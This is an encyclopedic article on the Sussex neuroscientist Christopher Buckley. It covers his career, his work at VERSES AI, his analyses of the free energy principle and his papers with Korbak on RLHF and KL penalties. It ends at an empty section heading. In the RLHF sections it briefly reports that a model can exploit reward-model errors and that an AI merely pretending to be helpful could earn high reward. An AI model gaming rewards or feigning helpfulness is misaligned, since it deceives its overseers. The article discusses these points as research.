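# Christopher L. Buckley: career and main works of a Sussex computational neuroscientist

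## Education, posts at Sussex and work for VERSES AI

Christopher L. Buckley is Professor of Neural Computation at the University of Sussex. He works mainly on active inference, a theory that describes perception and action as parts of a single process of approximate reasoning about probabilities. By 2022 he was also doing research for VERSES AI, a company that tried to turn the theory into commercial software.

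Buckley's work has two audiences that seldom read each other. Neuroscientists know him for models of brains and behaviour based on the theory behind active inference, and for a 2017 review that explains the mathematics of that theory in enough detail for a newcomer to check it. People who align language models, which means getting them to behave as their makers and users intend, know him for two papers on training such models with human preferences, which Tomek Korbak led and Buckley co-wrote. The first paper is based on variational inference, the method that the 2017 review explains for brains.

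### From physics to robots to brains

Buckley graduated from Edinburgh in 2000 with a first-class Master of Physics and went on to an MSc at Sussex in 2001 in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems, the study of how adaptive behaviour arises in animals, robots and simulated creatures. He worked in the computer games industry for several years, then returned to academia and completed a doctorate in cognitive robotics at the University of Southampton in 2008. He then moved into neuroscience with a postdoctoral position at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Tokyo. Sussex hired him as a lecturer in neural computation in 2014, promoted him to senior lecturer in 2018 and made him professor in 2022, according to the IM2 Lab's *the research team* page.

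Robotics continued to influence Buckley's work. An older staff page, the Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics' *People and contacts*, describes his research as drawing out what "a situated, embodied and dynamic perspective on cognition" implies for neuroscience. In this view, an animal's brain is part of a body acting in the world, so what the animal senses depends on what it has just done. An experiment that holds the animal still and presents stimuli to it breaks this loop between action and sensation. In 2018, Buckley and Taro Toyoizumi of RIKEN published a theory of how this feedback through the environment can change the gain of neurons and stabilize their activity.

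The University of Sussex's *Professor Chris Buckley* page also describes a laboratory project with the Sussex neuroscientist Leon Lagnado, funded by the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. They planned to put larval zebrafish in a virtual-reality swimming environment and image neurons across the whole brain with light-sheet microscopy. When a fish swims, the scene moves across its eyes, and the fish has to tell that motion from motion caused by something else. It should also notice when its swimming fails to move the scene as expected, since that means it has lost control of its surroundings. Buckley and Lagnado wanted to find the circuits that make these distinctions and build a computational model of them. Active inference is meant to solve this kind of problem, in which an animal predicts the sensory results of its own movements and has to explain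 the mismatch when the prediction fails, but the project's design does not depend on that theory.

According to the programme notes for his September 2023 appearance on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, in Metacast's *Autopoitic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Buckley came from robotics to the free energy principle, the broader claim on which active inference builds, as a sceptic and became convinced that it was the right framework. The notes paraphrase him and do not explain what changed his mind. They also describe his position in a dispute with the enactivists, a school in cognitive science that rejects the picture of the mind as an information processor. Some enactivists had argued that the free energy principle belongs to that picture. Buckley thought the dispute was about "operational closure", the enactivist idea that the processes in a living thing form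 a network that sustains itself, rather than about dynamical systems against information theory. He also took the pragmatic view that a system can fairly be said to have goals if saying so helps to explain how it behaves.

### Groups, students and colleagues at Sussex

Buckley's post is in Informatics, within the university's AI Research Group. According to the University of Sussex's *AI Research Group* page, the group came from a merger of the Data Science group with Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems, Buckley's former group, which had the same name as his master's degree. The same page lists him as co-director of the Sussex Centre for Sensory Neuroscience and Computing, with the neuroscientist Tom Baden and others. At the centre, laboratories from three schools study the senses and the computations behind them. He is also on the faculty of Sussex Neuroscience, which, according to its *People*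 page, spans Life Sciences, Psychology, Engineering and Informatics, and the medical school that Sussex shares with Brighton.

Buckley's laboratory, Inference in Minds and Machines (IM2), studies control and optimisation in neural processing, in both living and artificial systems. One line of work applies variational Bayesian methods to control problems, with active inference as the leading example. The other concerns local learning, in which each connection in a network adjusts using only nearby signals, as real synapses presumably must. Standard deep learning does not work this way, and the lab hopes that local rules will lead to both a better account of the brain and more efficient algorithms.

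In about 2024 the lab listed one postdoctoral fellow and four doctoral students. Paul Kinghorn, the postdoc, took a mathematics degree in 1988 and worked in finance for thirty years before moving into neuroscience. Poppy Collis was studying decision-making by approximate Bayesian inference. Francesco Innocenti and Ryan Singh worked on the theory of brain-inspired learning and on Bayesian models of intelligence, and Miguel de Llanza Varona worked on the free energy principle and predictive coding. None of the five is on the AI group's current list of staff and students, so the lab's membership has probably changed.

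MetaTool, a project under the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme, aimed to build a computational model of how an autonomous system could invent tools. It paid for Collis's doctorate, and the British research agency UKRI funded Kinghorn's fellowship as part of the project. Kinghorn's task was to investigate whether active inference can explain metacognition, an animal's or machine's awareness of its own decision-making. VERSES paid for de Llanza Varona's studentship, so the company that employed Buckley also funded his university laboratory. This is fairly common in machine learning, but it is relevant when reading the papers.

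Six collaborators recur in his work. The closest at Sussex is Anil Seth, Professor of Cognitive and Computational Neuroscience, who directs the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science. The centre's *People* page lists Buckley among its faculty, and the two have supervised students together. In *Leverhulme doctoral programme*, a mailing-list message seeking doctoral students for 2020, Buckley invited applicants to study active inference "in brains and machines" with him and "the venerable" Seth.

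Karl Friston, a professor at University College London, originated the free energy principle. He was connected to Buckley partly through VERSES. Friston joined the company to direct its AI research, according to CDO Magazine's *Karl Friston joins VERSES as Chief Scientist* (2023).

Alexander Tschantz was a doctoral student of Seth and Buckley at Sussex. Beren Millidge was their co-author but not their student. According to the VERSES Research Lab page, Tschantz and Millidge both belonged to the company's research group by late 2022. That year they wrote a paper on predictive coding with Seth and Buckley, and Millidge and Buckley wrote one on active inference by themselves.

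Korbak also earned a doctorate at Sussex under Buckley and Seth, and is Buckley's link to language models. Manuel Baltieri, an earlier doctoral student of Buckley's, worked with him on how active inference relates to control engineering, the field that covers thermostats and autopilots.

### VERSES AI, 2022 to 2026

Buckley had joined the VERSES research group by November 2022, though the exact date is not public. The group then had a base in Los Angeles and said it had strong connections to Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems at Sussex. Its members wanted machine learning to draw on physics and neuroscience, and they published on statistical physics and the philosophy of mind as well as algorithms. Buckley kept his Sussex post throughout.

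His title is almost as hard to establish. In *Autopoietic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle* (2024), a short notice about the podcast, VERSES called him its "ML lead", for machine learning. Elsewhere on its site, the company used the same words for another researcher, Jeff Beck, so the phrase describes a job and may never have been a formal rank.

VERSES's *Chris Buckley* page lists two research posts under his name. One is about playing Atari games with active inference, work that led in 2025 to a game-playing system called AXIOM. The other, VERSES's *NeurIPS 2024 Retrospective*, reports on a large machine learning conference and is the plainest statement of the bet he and the company were making. It argued that computing power would keep growing but the supply of public text would not, so methods that depend on both might be near their limits, and it quoted well-known researchers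 who had said much the same at the conference. It treated as open whether mainstream engineers would rediscover the principles of natural intelligence by brute force or the field would have to step back and borrow them from nature, and concluded, "We're betting on the latter".

Large models have kept improving since then, and VERSES ran short of money before it could bring its own approach to market. In February 2026 the company announced that its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned for personal reasons, René as chief executive and Mapes as "Global Brand Ambassador". Both also left the board. David Scott, the interim chief executive, promised to turn the company's research into products and to seek revenue first in financial services.

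Four months later, on 18 June 2026, VERSES (2026) said it would stop all AI research and development and look for another line of business. The board cited limited capital, the state of the product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Scott said the company had already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he took over, and that he had failed to close a merger, an asset sale or a new funding round. The president and the chief technology officer resigned after disagreements with the board, including one over unpaid wages. The company accepted Friston's resignation in the same announcement and gave no reason for it.

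None of this is much evidence about whether active inference works. The board gave commercial reasons for the closure, and a company can run out of cash whether or not its idea is good. But the closure ended the main attempt to develop Buckley's kind of research inside a business with a staff of specialists.

The announcement does not mention Buckley, and neither he nor the company appears to have said publicly when his work there ended or what he has taken up since. He is still Professor of Neural Computation at the University of Sussex, according to the AI group's *People* page, which lists interests in active inference, control theory and machine learning.

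### Five ideas behind the papers

Readers of Buckley's papers need a few ideas from statistics and machine learning, which a simple computer game can explain. *JAXbounce* (2026) tests active inference agents with a game loosely modelled on Pong, in which the agent has to get a bat under a ball falling from the top of the screen. In the easy version, the ball drops straight down at a constant speed. In the medium version, its speed differs from trial to trial and the agent has to work it out. The hard version adds a sideways angle of 35 degrees.

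In a simplified medium version, balls come in only two speeds, fast and slow, equally often. Before looking, the agent should give each speed a probability of 50%, which is its prior. It then gets a blurred glimpse of a kind that fast balls produce 80% of the time and slow balls 20% of the time. The agent should now give a probability of 80% that the ball is fast, and about 94% after a second, independent glimpse of the same kind. The updated probabilities are the posterior, and Bayesian inference is the procedure for getting from the prior to the posterior.

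To do this, the agent needed to know how often each speed produces each kind of glimpse and how common each speed is overall. Together these form a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes (here the speed) produce data (the glimpses). Inference works backwards, from the data to the cause. The agent's model may be wrong about how the game actually works, which *JAXbounce* calls the generative process. In the hard version, an agent whose model leaves out the sideways angle will miss the ball even though it reasons correctly from that model.

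KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be thought of as the average extra surprise from expecting the wrong distribution. If 80% of balls are fast but an agent expects an even split, its average surprise will be about 0.28 bits (the usual unit of information) higher than that of an agent with the right expectations. If the two distributions are identical, the KL divergence is zero. Unlike an ordinary distance, it changes when the distributions are swapped. If the split is even but the agent expects 80% fast balls, the KL divergence is 0.32 bits. The choice of order matters a good deal in practice.

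The posterior is easy to compute by hand when there are only two possible speeds, but the exact calculation quickly becomes impossible when speeds, angles and positions vary continuously and the agent has a whole image to explain at every moment. The agent would have to sum over every combination of causes that could have produced the data. Variational inference approximates the posterior instead. The agent picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, which need only a centre and a width, and searches it for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior. It cannot compute that divergence without the true posterior, so it minimises a substitute that it can compute, the variational free energy. The *JAXbounce* agents predict where things will be, then use variational inference to correct the prediction against what they observe.

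If the divergence reaches zero, the approximation equals the posterior and the inference problem is solved. However, *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), a study of autonomous agents that discusses active inference, points out that this still comes "without a clear definition of a correct answer". This is a fair point, because an exact posterior is correct only relative to its generative model, and variational inference does not by itself supply a good model.

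Reinforcement learning starts instead with what the agent should achieve. The designer gives the agent a reward, such as one point for each catch, and a training procedure makes movements that tend to earn points more likely. The agent can improve its score with or without a model of the ball. The active inference agent in *JAXbounce* chooses its movements based on what it predicts it will observe, using the same kind of objective that governs its perception. Reinforcement learning can also train a language model, in which case the actions are the words it writes and the reward is a score for the finished answer.

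## The free energy principle: explaining it, building agents on it and testing it

By 2017 Karl Friston and his colleagues had been publishing on the free energy principle for more than a decade. Supporters said the principle unified perception and action, and even underlay some of Freud's ideas. The mathematics was hard for outsiders to check because it drew on statistical physics, machine learning and neuroscience, its notation changed from paper to paper, and many published simulations ran on ready-made software that hid how they worked.

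*The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), by Buckley, Chang Sub Kim, Simon McGregor and Anil Seth, sets out one widely used version of the theory in a single article and includes the code for a small simulated agent. Kim was in the physics department of Chonnam National University in South Korea, and the other three were at Sussex. They wanted readers to see what the theory has to assume, and they left open whether its large claims were true.

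### Why free energy bounds surprise

Living things stay within narrow limits. A fish, for example, spends nearly all its time in water and soon dies on dry land. In the theory, "surprise" is a technical term for how improbable an observation y is under the organism's generative model, and it equals −ln p(y). An organism that keeps its surprise low over a lifetime stays in the conditions that its model treats as normal.

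Computing surprise exactly would take the same impossible sum over hidden causes, x, as exact Bayesian inference. The organism can instead use q(x), its current approximation to the posterior, and compute the variational free energy:

F = average over q(x) of [ln q(x) − ln p(x, y)]

The organism has both ingredients, since q is its own approximation and p(x, y) is its generative model. The joint probability p(x, y) equals p(x | y) times p(y), and putting that into the formula gives:

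F = KL[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)] − ln p(y)

A KL divergence is never negative, so free energy can never be lower than surprise. The second formula shows two ways to reduce free energy. Perception changes q, which shrinks the KL divergence but doesn't change the surprise, because the observation has already happened. To reduce the surprise, the organism has to act and get different observations.

### From free energy to prediction errors

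An average over a whole distribution is still awkward to compute, so Buckley and colleagues follow Friston in assuming that q is a narrow bell curve. This is the Laplace approximation. Only the centre of the curve, μ, then matters. If the generative model also consists of bell curves, and the predicted observation is simply μ, the free energy reduces to this, apart from constants:

E = (y − μ)² / 2σ_y + (μ − m)² / 2σ_m

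Here m is what the organism expected beforehand, and σ_y and σ_m are the variances of the observation and the prior. The first term is a sensory prediction error, and the second measures how far the estimate is from m. Each error is weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so it counts for more when the variance is small.

Suppose the prior is 3 with a variance of 1, and the organism observes 5. Perception works by gradient descent, so the estimate μ moves in whichever direction lowers E. If the sensory variance is also 1, the two errors have equal weight and the estimate settles at 4. If the sensory variance is 4, the observation has only a quarter as much weight, and the estimate settles at 3.4, where (5 − μ)/4 equals μ − 3.

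With a sensory variance of 1, E falls from 2 to its minimum of 1 as the estimate moves from 3 to 4. The remaining value is the surprise of observing 5 when the model predicted something near 3. In this simple case, free energy equals surprise because the bell curve matches the true posterior exactly.

Now suppose that the 5 is a temperature and the organism can move. The slope of E with respect to the observation is (y − μ)/σ_y, which is positive as long as the reading is above the estimate, so gradient descent on action takes the organism somewhere cooler. The estimate falls with the reading until both reach 3 and E is zero. The prior, which was a forecast when the organism could only watch, is now a target. With a sensory variance of 4, the organism still reaches 3, but the initial push is 0.4 instead of 1, because the higher variance reduces the weight of the error that drives the movement.

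A brain would need many layers of such errors, each layer predicting the one below. This arrangement is called predictive coding, and Buckley and his colleagues later used it to train neural networks.

### Agents that act on their predictions

The agent in the 2017 review does much the same thing on a line with a heat source at one end. It starts where the temperature is 20 and has to find a place where it is 4. It senses the temperature and how fast it is changing. Its generative model treats the temperature as drifting towards 4 by itself. The temperature at any given spot actually stays the same, so the agent can make the prediction come true only by moving.

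Buckley and colleagues kept the agent still for the first quarter of the run. When its model gave equal weight to its senses and its expectations, its estimate of the temperature settled between 4 and 20. When they gave its senses far more weight, the estimate was correct. Once the equal-weight agent could move, it moved away from the heat until the reading was 4. Inference reduced free energy first, and movement then reduced it further.

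The simulation shows that the equations work together, but its designers supplied most of what the agent needed. They wrote its generative model by hand and gave it the formula for how its movement changes the temperature. Friston's proposal for doing without such a formula is that the brain only has to predict the sensations from the muscles and joints, and simple reflexes then carry out the movement. The review presents this as an interesting alternative to standard accounts of motor control but does not endorse it. The authors also warn that behaviour is extremely sensitive to the assumed variances and that gradient descent can get stuck. Explaining where the priors come from is a key challenge for Bayesian models in general. The authors think the theory partly answers it, because each layer of a many-layered model can supply the priors for the one below. Whether that is practical for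 an agent that has to act was still to be established.

In 2017, Buckley and Manuel Baltieri published an active inference model of phototaxis, movement guided by light. In 2018 they used active inference to give a probabilistic interpretation of the PID controller, a standard feedback method in engineering. Alexander Tschantz, Seth and Buckley worked on "action-oriented" models, which need to be accurate only about the parts of the world that matter for the agent's actions. This reduces the need to write a complete model of the world by hand. Tschantz, Baltieri, Seth and Buckley then applied active inference to reinforcement learning benchmarks in *Scaling active inference* (2019). *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) lists this paper among several similar attempts as evidence that the approach had spread beyond small simulations.

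### Where does curiosity come from?

The temperature agent reacts to the error it has now. An agent that plans has to compare whole sequences of actions, whose observations it has not yet made. Active inference scores each plan by its expected free energy. The agent has a second, biased generative model in which the observations it prefers are likely, and it predicts what each plan would lead to. Lower scores are better, and the score for a single future step is roughly:

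expected free energy = expected surprise under the agent's preferences − expected information gain

Information gain is the KL divergence between what the agent would believe after the observation and what it believed before. The agent therefore favours plans that lead to preferred outcomes and plans that yield information. Many reinforcement learning systems explore only because a designer has added a bonus for novelty. Friston and his colleagues argued that active inference produces curiosity without such a bonus, because an agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so and must therefore choose plans with low expected free energy.

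Millidge and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Free energy can be extended into the future in more than one way, and the most natural way gives a different formula. Ordinary free energy compares the generative model with the agent's beliefs after an observation, while expected free energy uses the beliefs from before it. When they kept the original comparison and averaged over future observations, they got a quantity they named the free energy of the future. It contains the same information gain, but with a plus sign, so learning counts against a plan. Subtracting the information gain from it gives exactly the expected free energy. In their view, curiosity is in the formula "by construction".

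They also found that the free energy of the future is never lower than the expected surprise, just as ordinary free energy is never lower than surprise. Expected free energy is normally lower than the expected surprise, so minimising it pushes it further from the quantity it should approximate.

In the game with the falling ball, suppose an agent gives even odds to a fast or a slow ball and has no preference about which result it sees. It can take a blurred glimpse, which is right 80% of the time, or watch a coin toss, which has nothing to do with the ball. The glimpse has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits and the coin has none. The expected free energy is 0.72 bits for the glimpse and 1 bit for the coin, so an agent minimising it takes the glimpse. The free energy of the future is 1 bit for both, because its penalty for learning cancels out the glimpse's better accuracy. Millidge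 and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. In this example the agent is only indifferent, but that is enough to refute the claim that curiosity follows from minimising free energy into the future.

Their replacement is the free energy of the expected future, the KL divergence between what the agent predicts will happen and what it would like to happen. It is easy to grasp, and once an observation has been made it reduces to ordinary variational free energy, so the same quantity can be used for both perception and planning. Because it contains the same information gain term as expected free energy, the authors infer that agents using either would explore in the same way. That seems too strong, because the new score also has a term that favours unpredictable observations. In the game, this term offsets the value of the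 glimpse, and both options score zero.

The paper does not advise against using expected free energy, and it notes that its conclusions might change in continuous time, where Friston first developed the theory. It also leaves open which quantity, if any, the free energy principle requires an agent to minimise.

Active inference is closely related to control as inference, a machine learning approach that also treats choosing an action as a probability problem. They differ mainly in how they represent goals. Control as inference adds a yes-or-no variable for whether behaviour was optimal, assumes that it was, and infers which actions would have led to that. Active inference instead builds preferences into the generative model itself, as with the temperature agent's belief in a drift towards 4. Tomek Korbak and Buckley later also treated the fine-tuning of language models as a form of inference.

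### Testing the physics

All these agents minimise some kind of free energy because their designers wrote equations that make them do it. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) and related papers, Friston makes the much larger claim that any system with the right kind of boundary can be described as performing Bayesian inference about its surroundings, whether or not anybody designed it to. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley tested the mathematics behind that claim in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). Friston commented on the manuscript, and *Physics of Life Reviews* published it in 2022.

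Friston's argument divides the world into internal states, external states and a layer of sensory and active states between them. In a cell, the membrane can be the middle layer. Inside and outside influence each other only through this layer. The argument also requires the layer to be a Markov blanket, which means that anyone who knew its present state would learn nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. Finally, there must be no "solenoidal coupling", meaning that the part of the system's motion that circulates, like water around a drain, does not link one group of states to another.

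Aguilera and colleagues chose about the simplest systems that could meet these conditions. These systems follow linear equations with random noise, in which each variable tends to return to a resting value and the variables are only weakly linked. The equations can be solved on paper. The researchers reasoned that if the argument failed for systems this simple, it was unlikely to succeed for anything as complex as an animal.

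A Markov blanket appeared in the roughest approximation, which includes only the most direct effects of the links. It usually disappeared in the next approximation, because a disturbance in the middle layer can affect both the inside and the outside, which stay correlated after the layer has changed. Blankets remained where the numbers happened to cancel and in some special layouts, such as a weakly linked loop in which influence runs in only one direction.

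The condition on solenoidal coupling was even stricter. To meet it, the authors had to remove some links and make the remaining links between groups equally strong in both directions. Living things are rarely so symmetrical. The two faces of a cell membrane differ, and an organism has to control the matter and energy it takes in and expels.

One assumption held in many linear systems, namely that there is a mapping between the most likely internal state and the most likely external state. The internal state can therefore be said to track the external one. But this mapping exists with or without a Markov blanket, so it is not evidence that the blanket is responsible for it.

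The authors then asked what they could learn from the principle about a system that met every condition. The free energy gradient describes the system's average flow, which is the average rate of change across all the trajectories that pass through a given state of the middle layer. This averaging discards the system's history. In simulations with weak random links, the path predicted from the average flow diverged from the system's actual path, even with very little noise. In a system of two variables, the real trajectories spiralled in towards a resting point while the average flow pointed away from it. The authors compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one organism will do.

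This does not show that active inference agents fail. The authors say that theories such as predictive coding do not depend entirely on the principle's mathematics, though much of these theories' authority comes from it. They did not test strongly linked or nonlinear systems, where they expected the problems to get worse, and left that work to others.

### The replies

Three replies appeared in April and May 2022, all from researchers developing Friston's principle, though Friston signed none of them. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) accepted that a boundary with no direct links across it does not guarantee a Markov blanket, but showed that it does when there is no solenoidal coupling between the groups. This result is of little use if such coupling is rarely absent, as Aguilera and colleagues had found. Heins and Da Costa replied that how rare this is depends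 on the systems considered. In a large system whose parts interact only with their neighbours, most of the possible couplings are zero, and the probability that the solenoidal coupling vanishes approaches one as the system grows. They say it is an open question whether real systems fit this description.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, called the results accurate but denied that they undermine the principle. They blamed some of the trouble on a 2020 paper that Friston co-wrote. One of its equations left out a symbol for an average and so seemed to equate the average flow with the movement of the average state. On their reading, this equality was never part of the principle. They also wrote that the principle "says nothing about whether systems actually do really minimise free energy gradients" or can merely be described that way.

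That is a fair correction, but it makes the principle much more modest and does not answer the harder objection. Aguilera and colleagues had already considered the weaker reading, in which systems minimise free energy only on average, and argued against it with the example of the spiral, which the reply does not discuss.

The dispute was friendly. Three of the four people who wrote the replies listed an affiliation with VERSES, the company Buckley also came to work for.

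Dalton Sakthivadivel also replied alone, in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), and conceded that the usual version of the principle, which uses probabilities of states, is the wrong tool for certain simple systems. Sakthivadivel conjectured that restating the principle in terms of whole paths through time would solve the problem. This at least addresses the right complaint, since a path contains the history that an average over states leaves out.

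## Aligning language models: two papers with Tomek Korbak

In December 2022, Buckley co-wrote a paper that applied variational inference to language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. It learns these probabilities in pretraining by imitating a huge quantity of writing, including the insults and falsehoods in it. The usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then fine-tune the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. They also penalize the language model for departing from what it would have written before fine-tuning.

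This is the KL penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued that the rest of the procedure depends on it, although it could easily be mistaken for a practical fix. Ethan Perez was then at New York University.

### Why maximising reward is not enough

Suppose a model can answer a customer in three ways. It gives a rude reply with probability 0.70, a curt one with 0.25 and a kind one with 0.05, and the reward model scores these 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.35. Moving a little probability to the kind reply always raises the average, so training that only maximises reward pushes the model towards giving the kind reply every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

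There are usually many acceptable things to write, but maximising reward drives the model towards whichever scores highest. In 2021 Khalifa and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for any text that contained the word "Paris". Extra mentions earned nothing and countless sentences would have qualified, yet the model ended up repeating the word as often as it could. Better exploration does not solve the problem, and Korbak and colleagues argue that a better reward does not either, because even if one text really were the best, nobody would want a model that wrote nothing else.

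RLHF therefore maximises a different quantity:

J = average over π of r(x) − β KL[π ‖ π₀]

Here π is the fine-tuned model, π₀ is the original, r(x) is the reward for text x, and β sets the price of moving away from the original. The best possible π has an exact formula:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, write the KL divergence as the average of ln π(x) − ln π₀(x). The objective is then the average over π of r(x) + β ln π₀(x) − β ln π(x). By the definition of π*, the first two terms equal β ln π*(x) + β ln Z, so:

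J = β ln Z − β KL[π ‖ π*]

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. For the three replies, the formula gives these probabilities:

| | Rude | Curt | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

At β = 1, leaving the model unchanged scores 0.35, which is its average reward with no penalty. Always giving the kind reply earns a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 3, for a score of −1. The optimum scores 0.56. As β approaches zero, the optimal probability of the kind reply approaches 1, so the model again collapses to a single reply.

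### Fine-tuning as inference

Dividing J by −β gives KL[π ‖ π*] − ln Z, which has the same form as variational free energy. In this interpretation, the original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence and π* is the posterior. RLHF is then variational inference, because it searches for the distribution closest to π* that the neural network can represent.

The reading is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then the original model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Positive rewards cannot be log probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed one, but subtracting a constant from every reward can fix this without changing π*. Halving β has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice.

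Korbak and colleagues think the main practical benefit of this view is that it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means deciding which distribution the developers want. They need not define it with the exponential formula. If they ban the rude reply, the curt and kind replies get 0.83 and 0.17, still in their original ratio of five to one. Inference means producing text from that distribution, and fine-tuning is only one way to do it. The developers could also leave the model unchanged, discard any rude reply and sample again. A bad result can then occur because the developers chose the wrong target or because the training missed it.

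"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" also questions whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for aligning language models. Maximising reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF. The paper therefore attributes RLHF's success to minimising this divergence. The mathematics is sound, but describing RLHF as reinforcement learning and describing it as Bayesian inference are equivalent. No experiment on RLHF alone can decide between them, so the argument rests on how the other two methods perform.

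The paper also cites active inference, and Buckley's 2017 review, as a framework that treats an agent as a generative model. Buckley had proposed, with Millidge and Tschantz, replacing expected free energy with a KL divergence from preferred outcomes. According to the paper, such frameworks "naturally avoid the distribution collapse problem". That conclusion seems hasty, because an agent with a very narrow preferred distribution will behave narrowly under any of these frameworks, as the temperature agent did when it headed for 4 every time.

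The paper lists several limitations. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Annotators also often disagree. In two well-known studies, pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. The Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β. It also did not explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, a regularity that Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

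### Should a model just give the best answer?

Several alignment researchers who discussed the paper online accepted the mathematics but doubted the conclusion. One objected that a decision-making system should pick the output that looks best given what it knows. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze does not need several slightly longer ones. Korbak answered that the right approach depends on whether the model is meant to be a decision-maker or a store of knowledge and common sense. The paper partly concedes the point in a footnote about translation and summarisation, where people often want one best output. It adds that a full distribution still shows how certain the model is, and that comparing several samples often gives a better answer than taking the most probable one.

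The same critic argued that if people want variety, the reward should include it. A user who asks for ten solutions could give the tenth less credit if it resembles the other nine, and closeness to internet text is an odd substitute for that. Korbak replies most fully in a doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), arguing that nobody can be certain of having the right reward function, while human writing contains a great deal of information about what people value. Staying close to that writing should keep a model's behaviour understandable. This is a good reason to keep the penalty, but the 2022 paper gave a different one, which was supposed to hold even for a perfect reward.

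Models that act over many steps, such as by querying a search engine and reading the results, are a harder case. Korbak suggested treating such a model as a separate distribution for each situation, and accepted that each one would probably collapse to a single best action, writing, "Arguably, that's what you want in RL." Language models now often work as agents, so this concession applies to much more of their use than it did in 2022.

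Jacob Hilton argued, more practically, that any method that raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves would probably work, with or without an explicit penalty. Korbak replied that such limits are effectively KL penalties. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues doubt that the formal result covers these implicit penalties, though they think the difference may not matter much in practice.

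Hubinger and colleagues care whether the result holds in practice because it affects safety. If it does, RLHF produces a text predictor that assumes some condition is true, and they had hoped to build safe systems from such predictors. If it doesn't, RLHF might produce an agent with its own aims. They add that even a true predictor could assume the wrong condition, since "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" would both earn a high reward. They also noticed that fine-tuned models often produce only a few kinds of output, a problem known as mode collapse, and took this as a sign that real training departs from the Bayesian ideal.

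### Does the KL penalty preserve variety?

Later work has complicated that last inference, because the Bayesian ideal can itself be collapsed. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the same formula for π* to show that if two outputs are equally likely under the original model, the ratio of their probabilities under π* is exp(difference in reward/β). Setting β to 0.001, which they call common, amounts in Bayesian terms to counting each piece of evidence a thousand times, so a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output about 10⁴³ times as likely.

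They found a different problem when rewards are equal. In mathematics and programming, developers often use a checker that gives 1 for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers is then the same in π* as in the original model for any β, so a rare but correct method stays rare compared with a common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answer either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model had been more likely to give. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached π*, under which 1 would still be more likely, so some of the loss of variety must have come from the training process itself.

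To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues change the target distribution. They pick a threshold for a good answer and raise the rewards of the rarer good answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. With a threshold of 1 and β = 1, the rude, curt and kind replies would have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. With the changed rewards, many runs of the same test gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. They still recommend thinking of RLHF as matching a target distribution, so they support the 2022 paper's framework but correct its account of what the KL penalty achieves.

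The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every output some probability, provided the original model did, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the proof would still hold if an output had a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for any user to ever see it.

The KL penalty does help in some conditions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that without it, the variety of a model's answers keeps falling during training. The penalty preserves some of that variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems. It is worth using when the original model is already capable, but it can hold back a weak one.

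Other researchers have tried to remove the cause of mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, as Korbak and colleagues had, but treats the KL penalty as a way to offset the problem that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a model gains less from repeating itself. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes matching a target distribution, particularly for reasoning models. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) still treats mode collapse as unsolved and trains directly for variety. On this point, the later work supports the critic who wanted variety in the reward more than it supports the 2022 paper.

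### Human preferences from the start of training

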